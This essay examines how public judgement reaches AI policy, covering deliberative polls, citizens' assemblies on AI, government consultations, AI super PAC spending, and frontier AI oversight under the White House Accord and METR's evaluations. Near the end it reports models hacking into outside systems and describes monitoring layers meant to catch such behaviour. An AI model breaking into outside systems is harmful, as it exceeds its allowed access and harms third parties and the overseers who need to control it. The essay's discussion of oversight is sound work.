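The people best placed to raise the alarm may also want something slightly different from what the public wants. Lundgren and Tallberg compared people who had high education, a high income and a professional or managerial job with people who had none of these. The gap in favour of safety was 8.5 points smaller in the first group, though that group more strongly preferred control by government to control by firms. People who know a lot about AI preferred safety as much as other respondents did, so they would probably make better watchdogs than people who are merely successful.

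Elections also work badly when a mistake is permanent. Voters can replace a council that approved an unpopular data centre, and the new council can refuse the next one. But if a government allows a dangerous AI system, a new government may be unable to withdraw it once people around the world have copies.

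## What happens when ordinary citizens deliberate about AI?

Citizens who spend a few days learning about and discussing AI can produce detailed demands. They often become more favourable to the technology but still want firm safeguards. The forums described here dealt mainly with everyday uses of AI, so they provide little evidence of how citizens would judge the dangers of the most advanced systems.

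A "mini-public" is a group of citizens, chosen by lot to resemble the population, who learn about an issue and discuss it. Downs argued that a voter among millions has little reason to study a policy. Someone discussing it in a group of a dozen has more reason, because she can influence the discussion and has to explain her views to the others.

### How a deliberative poll works

James Fishkin, who directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, is a leading advocate of the deliberative poll. It has six parts:

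1. Researchers recruit a random sample of the public and survey its members before they see any material.
2. Participants receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee of people with different views checks it for balance and accuracy.
3. Participants discuss the proposals in small, randomly assigned groups. A moderator raises the arguments on both sides without revealing a view of their own.
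4. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another, and all the groups hear the answers.
5. Participants answer the original questionnaire again, in confidence.
6. To show how much opinions would have changed anyway, a control group answers both surveys but gets no briefing and joins no discussion.

A citizens' assembly also recruits by lot and hears from experts, but its members write recommendations together and may vote on them. Those recommendations show what a group could agree on. A deliberative poll measures what individuals think after deliberating, without asking them to reach agreement.

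Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, argue that the discussion is essential, citing earlier deliberative polls in which people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. They also expected information alone to backfire among partisans, though Coppock's experiments are evidence against this.

### America in One Room

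Their own evidence comes from America in One Room, a deliberative poll held in Dallas in September 2019. Over a long weekend, 523 registered voters from across the United States considered 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. On 26 of these, most Democrats and most Republicans with an opinion took opposite sides, and at least 15% of each party took the most extreme position available.

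The parties' average positions moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals.

| Average support (0–10), before → after | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.1 → 4.7 | 3.8 → 2.3 |
| Rejoin a Pacific trade agreement | 7.2 → 8.6 | 4.2 → 6.2 | 2.9 → 2.4 |
| Government savings bond for every newborn | 6.8 → 3.5 | 2.7 → 1.4 | 4.1 → 2.2 |
| Federal minimum wage of $15 an hour | 8.3 → 6.3 | 3.3 → 2.6 | 5.1 → 3.8 |
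| Expand oil and gas production | 3.9 → 3.2 | 7.0 → 6.5 | 3.1 → 3.3 |

Democrats and Republicans sometimes moved closer by shifting in the same direction. Democrats became even more opposed to cutting refugee admissions, but the gap shrank because Republicans moved further the same way. Opinions moved left on immigration and foreign policy and right on the economy, where Democrats worried about the cost of some progressive proposals.

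Partisans who had started at 0 or 10 moved closer together on all 26 proposals, and the result held for every proposal when researchers compared them with the control group. The comparison helps rule out an effect of the scale itself, since people in both groups who started at either end could only stay there or move inwards.

Party hostility fell too. On the 100-point feeling thermometer, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. The control group's ratings hardly changed. For comparison, Americans' ratings of the opposing party in the ANES fell by 22 points between 2000 and 2024. The researchers attribute the participants' warmer ratings to meeting as equals and working together on questions for the experts.

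Most of these changes did not last. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues surveyed both groups again in July 2020, ten months after the weekend (*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, 2024). They combined the 26 disputed proposals into a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). Participants' average score on immigration had fallen from 4.3 to 3.2 over the weekend but was back to 4.0 by July. On the economy, it had risen from 4.3 to 4.8 and then returned to 4.3. Participants' warmer feelings towards the other party had also largely faded.

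Participants' engagement with politics lasted better. They followed the 2020 campaign more closely than the control group and were more likely to think their political opinions worth listening to. They were also more likely to know which party controlled each chamber of Congress. That knowledge had not increased by the end of the weekend, so they seem to have picked it up afterwards.

The most surprising difference was in voting. Shortly before the 2020 election, 59.5% of participants and 44.6% of the control group intended to vote for Joe Biden. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a "civic awakening", but they estimate that the change in participants' policy views over the weekend raised the chance of voting for Biden by only about two of those 15 percentage points. The participants' initial opinions of the candidates don't seem to account for the rest. Still, people who agree to spend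 a weekend discussing politics may react to an election year differently from other people, in ways that nobody measured.

### What citizens have asked for on AI

EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes in detail an assembly in French-speaking Switzerland. EPFL, a technology university in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva. Forty residents met for four days in November 2025. They heard from an EPFL professor about how AI works and what resources it needs, and talked to two members of the national parliament about regulation and data security. They then chose five issues and wrote 20 proposals.

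The members asked for a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit AI users and providers, and a task force on cybercrime. They wanted a label for work made by humans, and a right for authors to refuse to let AI use their work. They also proposed taxing providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and spending more public money on sports clubs, scouts, theatre and dance so that people keep meeting in person.

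These requests are more specific than the general wish for regulation that people express in surveys, though some remain vague, such as a call to "develop and adopt protective measures" for workers. Even after four days of deliberation, the members avoided some hard choices about costs. They asked for new spending on research, training, culture and policing, but the only new source of revenue they proposed was the tax on providers.

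In the exit survey, members reported a more favourable view of AI than before, and the change was statistically significant. There was no control group, but nothing other than the assembly is likely to have changed so many of their minds in two weeks. The main published findings concern attitudes to AI and to the assembly itself. A Belgian citizens' panel on AI in 2024 also tested its members' knowledge of AI, which is a better measure than attitudes of whether people have learned anything.

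Deliberation seems to have made people more open to AI in other forums too. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India took part in an online deliberative poll on AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes the forum, which involved Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but were open to these if the agents protected privacy or needed the user's approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about their cultural norms instead of making assumptions. The announcement gives no figures, so it isn't clear how many people changed their minds or by how much.

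Meta worked with Stanford on a deliberative poll about generative AI in 2023, with participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. In *Deliberation and AI Optimism*, Arnesen, Tai and Serban cite earlier research showing that such polls can make people more optimistic about AI. Deliberation also helped people form opinions. In the 2023 poll, the share of "no opinion" answers fell from 9.2% to 5.9% among participants but stayed at about 8% in the control group.

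The Swiss members became more optimistic about AI but still asked for audits, taxes and a new federal office, so more optimism need not mean less support for regulation. This fits Lundgren and Tallberg's finding that people who know more about AI support regulating it more.

Other forums have examined a single use of AI or a single law. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reports that a jury of 24 people met between September and December 2024 to consider AI in Irish healthcare. They made 25 recommendations, based on the belief that AI should always work alongside humans. They also wanted strong legislation to ensure that AI is used ethically.

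In October 2025, Stanford held a deliberative poll on the Colorado AI Act, a state law about algorithms that help make decisions about people. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, consumers' rights, and the legal duties of companies that develop or use these algorithms.

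An actual law is a harder test than a general question about regulation, because people have to consider who should do what. But the Colorado group had only 52 participants, so its margin of error on an evenly divided question is about 14 percentage points, compared with about 7 for the national group, and it could reveal only large differences. Colorado has since narrowed the law, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), so some of the provisions they discussed may no longer apply.

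### Everyday uses and catastrophic risks

| Forum | Participants | Organisers and partners | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-country forum, 2023 | 1,529 | Stanford, Meta | Generative AI and how it deals with users |
| Irish jury, 2024 | 24 | A platform for patient groups, science and industry | AI in healthcare |
| Colorado AI Act, 2025 | 202 nationally, 52 in Colorado | Stanford | Algorithms that make decisions about people |
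| AI agents, 2025 | 503 | Stanford, six companies | How agents should act for users |
| Swiss assembly, 2025 | 40 | EPFL, University of Geneva | AI in society |

None of these five forums focused mainly on catastrophic risk. The forum on agents came closest to advanced AI, but its reported conclusions are about how a product should treat its user. They don't address whether companies should build more powerful agents, or what to do if people lose control of them.

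The Swiss assembly could choose its own issues. In the regional survey that EPFL used to recruit members, 63% of 734 respondents said they were very or extremely concerned that AI systems could become too powerful or uncontrollable. The assembly's opening statement calls for limits on AI's ability to make decisions by itself, but none of the 20 proposals sets out how to impose those limits or how to prevent a catastrophe.

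One explanation is that members thought other problems were more urgent or easier to solve. Another is that they relied on what they had heard. The EPFL AI Center's list of topics for the first day's briefing includes the history of AI, its energy use and Swiss AI projects, but not loss of control.

Catastrophic risk would probably be harder to deliberate about because nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe, whereas Irish jurors could draw on their own experience as patients. This need not rule out deliberation, since participants in America in One Room changed their minds about the Iran nuclear agreement, which is also remote from daily life. A greater difficulty is deciding what counts as a balanced briefing when experts disagree about whether the danger is real. Giving both sides equal time would suggest that their views were about equally credible.

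Politicians and academics have proposed further assemblies. An Irish parliamentary committee recommended one in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The committee's vice-chair cited education, healthcare and public services as reasons for it. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* calls for a permanent British assembly on AI and society. Whoever sets each assembly's agenda would determine whether it considers catastrophic risk.

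### Who accepts the invitation

People who give up a weekend to discuss politics may differ from those who don't. For America in One Room, researchers randomly divided a sample of voters into a group they might invite and a control group. Participedia's *America in One Room* (2022) reports that 2,741 people in the group that might be invited completed the first survey and 526 of them attended. In the control group, 1,101 people completed the first survey and 844 completed the second.

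Participants differed from the control group despite the random division. Only volunteers went to Dallas, while the control group included people who would have refused to go. Participants were 11 percentage points less likely than the control group to have ended their education at or before high school, and 5 points less likely to be Republicans. They were also slightly more liberal before the discussions began.

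These differences make it harder to estimate what share of the whole public would support a policy after deliberating. They are less of a problem for measuring how opinions changed over the weekend, because researchers compare each group with its own starting point.

EPFL sent out 7,000 invitations in Switzerland, and its figures show who dropped out at each later stage.

| | Answered the survey | Willing to attend | Attended |
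|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 734 | 177 | 40 |
| With higher education | 44% | 49% | 38% |
| On the political right (8–10 on a 0–10 scale) | 11% | 7% | 8% |

People willing to take part were better educated and less right-wing than the other respondents. EPFL chose among them by a weighted lottery that gave members of underrepresented groups a better chance. This corrected the imbalance in education but only slightly reduced the political one.

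About 90% of the people invited to the assembly never replied, and a lottery can't correct for that. EPFL suspects that the technical subject discouraged people who felt they knew too little about AI. If so, the assembly provides the weakest evidence about the people whose competence sceptics doubt. It shows what willing citizens can do with four days and expert help, but people who didn't reply might do worse.

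### Who chooses the experts and the questions

Participants in a mini-public depend on the organisers for much of what they learn, so a biased briefing could lead them to a conclusion that looks like their own. This is hard to rule out in the case of the Swiss assembly. EPFL develops and researches AI, and an EPFL professor briefed the members on the first two days. In one of their proposals, the members asked for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL among the possible recipients.

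The members may well have reached this view on their own. In the recruitment survey, 57% of respondents already had high trust in universities to develop AI responsibly, while 10% had high trust in technology companies. Members also rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. But a high rating from participants is weak evidence of balance, because people can't easily notice an argument that nobody presented.

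The companies involved in the forum on agents also had an interest in its results. Outside academics and non-profit organisations, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing material and provided some of the experts. This is a safeguard against misleading information, but it does less to prevent organisers from leaving out an awkward question, such as whether a product should exist.

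America in One Room had stronger protection against bias because its advisers and experts came from opposing political camps. More than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group. The large shift towards more liberal views on immigration could still reflect bias in the material, though the shift to the right on the economy makes a general liberal bias less likely. A more convincing test would be to run the same poll twice, with rival organisers each choosing the briefing and experts, and see whether opinions moved the same way.

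### Do groups drift to extremes?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that discussion tends to push a like-minded group further in the direction it already leans, a pattern he called the law of group polarization. One cause is that members hear more new arguments for the side they already favor. Suppose ten people lean towards banning a technology. Each knows a different argument for the ban, and all of them know the same argument against it. After they talk, everyone has heard ten arguments for the ban and still only one against.

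The other cause is social comparison. People want the group's approval, so they move towards the view that seems to be winning, and those who disagree may keep quiet.

Deliberative polls try to prevent both. Random assignment mixes people with different views, and the briefing and the moderator supply arguments that a group might miss. Participants give their final opinions in confidence and never vote by show of hands. Members of an assembly are less protected from social pressure because they have to agree on a text. The Swiss members, for example, settled disagreements by voting after discussing the proposals.

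Research on deliberation in general is divided on whether it increases polarization. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 80 papers, which split about evenly between finding that deliberation increased polarization and finding that it reduced it. Goyal and colleagues also argue that studies of polarization are too narrow because they measure only how far apart opinions are. Two groups can end up equally divided even if people in one reconsidered their views and people in the other merely drifted together.

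| Invented example | Before | After, same order | After, mixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Carla | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Dev | 9 | 7 | 6 |

The final scores in both versions are 3, 4, 6 and 7, so a measure of spread can't distinguish them. In the first version, everyone has moved towards the middle and stayed in the same order. In the second, Ana has overtaken Ben, and Carla has overtaken Dev. Goyal and colleagues call this change in order "opinion mixing".

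They measure it with Kendall's tau, a statistic that compares every pair of people. Tau is the number of pairs that keep their order minus the number that swap, divided by the total number of pairs. In the mixed version of the example, four of the six pairs keep their order and two swap, so tau is (4 − 2) ÷ 6, or 0.33. If nobody changes places, tau is 1, and a lower figure means more mixing.

Goyal and colleagues applied this to two online deliberative polls that Stanford had run with Meta. The first, in 2022, was about bullying and safety in virtual worlds and had 6,342 participants in 32 countries. The second was the 2023 forum on generative AI.

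| | 2022, participants | 2022, control | 2023, participants | 2023, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical tau | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| Pairs that kept their order | 62% | 65% | 66% | 69% |
| Questions on which disagreement grew | 39% | 3% | 9% | 2% |

Opinions mixed more among participants than in the control group on 97% of the questions in 2022 and 93% in 2023. The effect was consistent but small. In the control group, which did not deliberate, about a third of pairs of people swapped order. Deliberation added only about two or three pairs in every hundred. Much of the swapping in the control group is probably the kind of unstable answering that Converse found in the 1960s.

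Goyal and colleagues interpret the extra mixing as a sign that people reconsidered their views. That is plausible, but participants would also have changed places more often if they had left the discussion confused and answered more randomly, and tau can't show which happened.

Disagreement grew on many of the questions about virtual worlds but shrank on 40 of the 44 questions about generative AI. These results don't support a general law that discussion drives people to extremes, at least under these conditions.

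Goyal and colleagues also studied transcripts from a third deliberative poll, in which 617 people at American colleges discussed political, climate and economic reforms in 116 small groups. A language model rated whether each statement supported the proposal and how well the speaker justified it. When a group voiced more support for a proposal, its members tended to move towards it, even those who had said nothing about it. The link was stronger when speakers justified their views, but new ideas made no clear difference.

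The researchers call this selective uptake of well-reasoned arguments. But a statement scored highly for justification if it included examples or anecdotes, so a moving story could have counted as a good reason. Sunstein's theory also predicts that groups will move towards whatever their members mostly say. Because the researchers did not control what people said, the transcripts can't show whether good reasons or social pressure had more influence.

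### When participants stop resembling the public

If a mini-public works, its members end up with different opinions from the people they are supposed to represent. Before the weekend in Dallas, 79% of Republican participants thought undocumented immigrants should have to return home before applying to live in the United States legally; afterwards, 40% did. The control group's views on policy hardly changed, so a politician who followed the participants would have gone against most Republican voters.

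Fishkin answers that a deliberative poll is meant to show what the public would think if it had considered the issue properly. On this view, it doesn't matter that participants' opinions later drifted back as memories faded and people returned to their usual sources of news.

That is a reasonable defence of using the results as advice, but not of treating them as public consent. The drift back also raises the question of which of the participants' opinions should count, because the later ones weren't necessarily less considered. By July 2020, participants had forgotten some of what they had learned in Dallas, but they had also lived through ten more months of events, including the start of a pandemic.

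Before the Swiss assembly on AI, 37% of the people surveyed felt positive about AI's effect on society and 31% felt negative. The assembly's 40 members then became more positive. A government could not take this as a sign that the Swiss public was becoming more favourable to AI, because only the members had attended the four days that changed their minds.

### AI as the mediator

Mini-publics are expensive, and a human moderator can guide only one small group at a time. Stanford's online platform already automates part of the moderator's job. In the polls that Goyal and colleagues studied, software queued speakers and gave each person up to 45 seconds at a time, and the groups voted on when to move to the next topic. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (Fishkin et al.) describes a larger experiment that tested whether automated deliberation could influence how people vote, with a follow-up at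 the American midterm elections a year later.

An AI mediator can also help a group write down what it agrees on. Tessler et al. (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested one called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It drafts group statements from participants' opinions on an issue, then revises the drafts after participants criticise them.

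Suppose three people want to stop the police from using facial recognition, and two want to allow it for serious crimes. A first draft might support a ban with an exception for murder and kidnapping. If one person objects that the police would abuse the exception, the next draft might require a judge's permission.

People endorsed the AI's statements more strongly than statements by a human mediator. Groups were also less divided after the AI mediation. When people only shared their opinions with one another, their groups did not become less divided, so hearing what the others thought does not explain the result. Drafting and revising the statements seems to have helped.

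People may all endorse a poor statement, because a mediator can win approval by leaving out the hardest part of a dispute or by choosing words that each side can read in its own way. The mediator also has some control over the outcome, because people respond to the draft they are given and may never think of another. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the results of deliberation should be clearly traceable to the process that produced them. That is harder when a language model writes the text, though publishing the drafts and criticisms would help.

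Drafting a statement for a group is also different from discussing an issue with one person. When Hewitt and colleagues had people discuss policies with a chatbot, the gap between Democrats and Republicans did not narrow as it had in deliberative polls. With an AI mediator, people at least have to respond to one another's objections, although they may lack the personal contact that probably reduced hostility in Dallas.

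Many people may not want an AI mediator. In a survey experiment with 1,850 Germans, people were less willing to join a deliberation when they read that AI, rather than humans, would do the same facilitation tasks. The Swiss members stressed that they had deliberated without AI. If AI mediation discourages people from taking part, it could make volunteers even less representative. This would matter most in a forum about AI, because the people who stayed away would probably include many who distrust the technology.

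## Does public judgement reach those who make AI policy?

Public judgement has a weak and uneven influence on AI policy. Voters express some of it in elections, but candidates win or lose for many other reasons. Governments that invited comments on AI heard from very few people and seldom showed that the comments had changed anything. The companies that build the most advanced systems largely make the decisions about them, and outsiders have only recently begun to publish reports based on what they saw inside those companies.

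### Money in the 2026 midterms

Both the AI industry and its critics tried to influence who would write the rules, mostly through super PACs. These American political committees can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept, reports that the two leading AI networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. Leading the Future favours light regulation and got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors. Public First wants stronger safety rules and has received money from Anthropic, so the contest was partly between AI companies.

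The two networks spent $21.3 million of that sum supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written a bill to regulate AI. Bores ran for Congress and lost the Democratic primary in June. Democrats in his district may have had many reasons to prefer his opponent, so the result doesn't show that they rejected his views on AI. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

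Leading the Future then held back its spending. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on the general election, and its network still had $34 million unspent. Only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) links the change of tactics to a backlash in both parties.

In competitive races, the industry's money mostly backed losers. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counts spending by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together. Their side lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided. Across all twelve, they spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans AI super PACs supported also lost.

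Public First overstated the results when it called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Democrats did well across the country, so many of those Republicans would probably have lost anyway, and White's totals don't separate AI money from cryptocurrency money.

An industry can also lose elections and keep its influence. White (2026) notes in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the super PACs won every race where their candidate was already sure to win. Money can't change who wins a safe seat, but the winner may remember who spent it. And a legislator who saw $21.3 million spent on one primary may quietly decide not to sponsor an AI bill.

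Voters also may not know who is behind the messages they hear. The Intercept found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog says this breaks federal disclosure rules. In 1988, California's voters could use the insurance industry's position as a shortcut for deciding how to vote only if they knew what it was.

### Asking the public for comments

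Governments can also ask people what they think between elections. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared consultations on AI in three countries.

| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI models that anyone can download | Plan for ethical and sustainable AI | Responsible AI |
| Open for comment | 20 February–27 March 2024 | 29 January–6 February 2024 | 1 June–4 August 2023 |
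| Submissions | 326 | 73 | 510 |
| Largest group | Individuals (74%) | Academics (58%) | Individuals (36% of published submissions) |
| Official response | Report in July 2024 | Final plan six days after the deadline | Interim response in January 2024 |

That is roughly one submission per million people in the United States, one per 700,000 in Colombia and one per 50,000 in Australia.

None of the three governments advertised widely. The American agency announced its consultation in speeches at Washington think tanks and in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Colombia's science ministry used its website and social media, but one of its posts appeared only five days before the deadline. Australia did the most, with an online town hall for 345 people and several smaller meetings. Australians may have been more willing to comment because an inquiry was then reporting on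 Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients.

The briefing material mostly suited people who already knew the subject. The United States provided background and definitions, then asked nine main questions and 52 sub-questions, of which most people answered only a few. Colombia released its draft plan two days before the consultation opened but did not attach it to the call for comments, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. Australia published a discussion paper and further reading that assumed some familiarity with AI governance.

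Three-quarters of the American submissions came from individuals, but that doesn't make the respondents typical of the public. Aaronson and Moreno think most respondents were insiders with a stake in whether companies release their models openly. Anonymous contributors strongly favoured open release.

The comments had no clear effect in the United States or Colombia. The American report said that the agency had sought comments but did not show what influence they had. Colombia's ministry told the researchers it had incorporated relevant contributions, but the final plan kept the draft's structure and content and marked no changes. Australia's interim response set out what people had said and what the government would do about it. For example, after submissions called for specialist oversight, the government set up a temporary expert group, which ran until September 2024.

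Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. This seems harsh on Australia, given the expert group, though a temporary committee is a modest result. They relied mainly on published documents, so they could have missed comments that changed an official's mind but weren't mentioned in those documents.

A consultation with few participants can still be useful, because one person who spots a flaw in a draft can help more than a thousand who endorse it. But officials then need to say which arguments they accepted and why. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, an average of only 32% of people think their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a consultation.

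### What happened when 37,000 people replied

Britain heard from many more people in 2003, when it held a national debate called GM Nation? on whether farmers should grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. An independent board oversaw hundreds of public meetings and collected about 37,000 questionnaires. More than half of respondents said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain.

The organisers expected the meetings to attract people with firm opinions, so they also recruited 77 people who had not been involved in the issue. They met in small groups, spent two weeks finding out about GM crops, and then met again. These recruits started out less certain than those who had volunteered for the debate. As they learned more, they became more willing to accept some benefits, such as medical uses, but their doubts about GM crops hardened. A separate survey by academics evaluating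 the debate found that the general public was also uneasy, but more ambivalent than the questionnaires suggested.

Self-selection therefore exaggerated how strongly people opposed GM crops, but it did not create the opposition. The recruited groups also differed from the forums on AI, where members tended to become more favourable to the technology, so learning about a technology doesn't always shift opinion in the same direction.

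In March 2004 the government answered that it would not impose a general ban and would judge each crop on the scientific evidence. It opposed growing GM beet and oilseed rape as farmers had grown them in field trials, which had found harm to wildlife, and it approved one type of GM maize with conditions. It also said that the GM industry would have to fund any compensation for other farmers. Bayer, which made the maize, abandoned it within weeks and blamed the conditions.

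The trials explain which crops the government opposed. The debate more plausibly influenced the conditions, since participants had worried about who would benefit and who would pay, but ministers had also received similar advice from elsewhere. Even with 37,000 replies and a formal answer, it is difficult to tell how much the public influenced the decision.

### Forums that nobody has to answer

No government had promised to act on or reply to the results of the five AI forums compared earlier, and there is no good evidence that any of the forums changed a law. Colorado narrowed its AI Act after Stanford's deliberative poll, but that doesn't show that legislators were following the participants. The Swiss members asked for a federal office and a new tax, which EPFL and the University of Geneva had no power to create.

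Companies can act faster than governments because they can change a product without waiting for a parliament. But outsiders can check whether a company followed a forum's advice only if it publishes detailed results and says what it changed.

Timing can also limit a forum's influence. Belgium's citizens' panel on AI met in 2024, after negotiators had agreed the main terms of the European Union's AI Act in December 2023. The panel was too late to shape the law, but it could still comment on how to apply it or what should come next.

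Some mini-publics have a stronger position. In Belgium's German-speaking region, parliament has to discuss the recommendations of its citizens' assemblies and give reasons for rejecting any. Ireland's advisory assembly on abortion recommended major changes to the law in 2017. A parliamentary committee examined its proposals, and about two-thirds of voters approved changing the constitution in a referendum the next year.

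The Irish committee that called for an assembly on AI in June 2026 was therefore asking for a process that has affected policy before. But the government has to propose an assembly, and parliament has to approve it. Fine Gael, which publicised the committee's call, belongs to the governing coalition, but it is unclear whether the government will act on it. An assembly would also depend on what AI developers were willing to tell it.

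### What the public can learn about advanced AI

Developers of advanced AI know far more about their systems than legislators or voters do. They also have stronger models than they have released, so a consultation or an assembly may discuss technology that the companies have already surpassed. Australia took more than seven months from opening its consultation to publish an interim response, which is enough time for a developer to train and test a new model.

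Elected bodies therefore need someone who can see inside the companies. American officials have begun to test some models before release, but under rules the public can't read. According to Fortune (2026), developers can voluntarily give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. A person familiar with the process said officials had not clearly defined a "state-of-the-art" model or a "national-security risk". Models that anyone can download appeared to be exempt.

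California instead uses a statute, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, though they choose their own risk thresholds. Ziosi (2026) writes in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will matter well beyond the state.

The federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

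1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into outside systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the first three and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The Accord creates no new legal requirements, though it leaves open future legislation. It also doesn't cover developers that did not sign, such as Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese companies. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that President Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

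The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House announced the ones below. The dates are from Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up a team of their own staff to watch how safe their models are |
| End of December 2026 | Bring in an auditor from outside the company |
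| End of December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for building technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt basic company rules that the controls must meet |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping to the Accord |

The last commitment is the weakest, because the companies only "will aim to" hold the meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. In Mascellino's account, they report to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires anyone to tell the public or Congress what the auditors find. A company could therefore meet every deadline without voters learning anything about its models.

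Some companies are letting evaluators publish. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't release everything itself, because some information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. It wants evaluators to examine that information and publish their reasoning, and says they should not hold shares in the company.

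Members of the public who know nothing about the technology can learn from one of METR's first reports under this arrangement that an informed outsider partly disagreed with Anthropic. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assesses the company's August account of the risks of AI that automates AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but added that those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

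However, the reader can't check who was right. For a second report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so the public at least knows what kinds of evidence are missing. But METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the public has to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

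People can use an evaluator's verdict as an information shortcut, as voters use endorsements in an election. The verdict is most useful when people know the evaluator's interests and the evaluator is free to criticise the company. METR's doubts about the warning threshold are some evidence of that freedom. But Anthropic grants access voluntarily and could withdraw it, which gives an evaluator a reason to avoid a serious dispute. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether this arrangement will produce meaningful oversight.

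Access also varies between companies. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November and presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the agreements may well fulfil those commitments but fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. If so, a company can satisfy the Accord without giving assessors the greater access it promised.

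Better access won't solve every problem, because AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). Slow publication is also a problem. METR published its verdict on Anthropic's July models in November, on the same day as its assessment of conditions in October. The October assessment shows that evaluators can report within weeks, but even that is too slow to inform a decision that a company makes in days.

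The public still learns some of the most important facts from journalists. According to Basu, the New York Times revealed on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An auditor who reported only to the board might have known this but been unable to tell anyone else.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

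One argument for leaving technical decisions to experts is that people outside the field can judge little about them. Most citizens and many legislators could not tell whether a test for dangerous AI behaviour was any good. An agency can hire people who can, show them information that would be dangerous to publish, and revise its tests without waiting for a new statute. Governments already approve medicines in roughly this way. Elected politicians set the agency's aims, choose its leaders and control its budget, so voters can punish those politicians if the agency fails.

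This argument holds only if the experts answer to an elected body. Auditors under the Accord answer to company boards, so the argument gives little support to the present American arrangement. It would support a public agency with the legal power to inspect models and delay their release.

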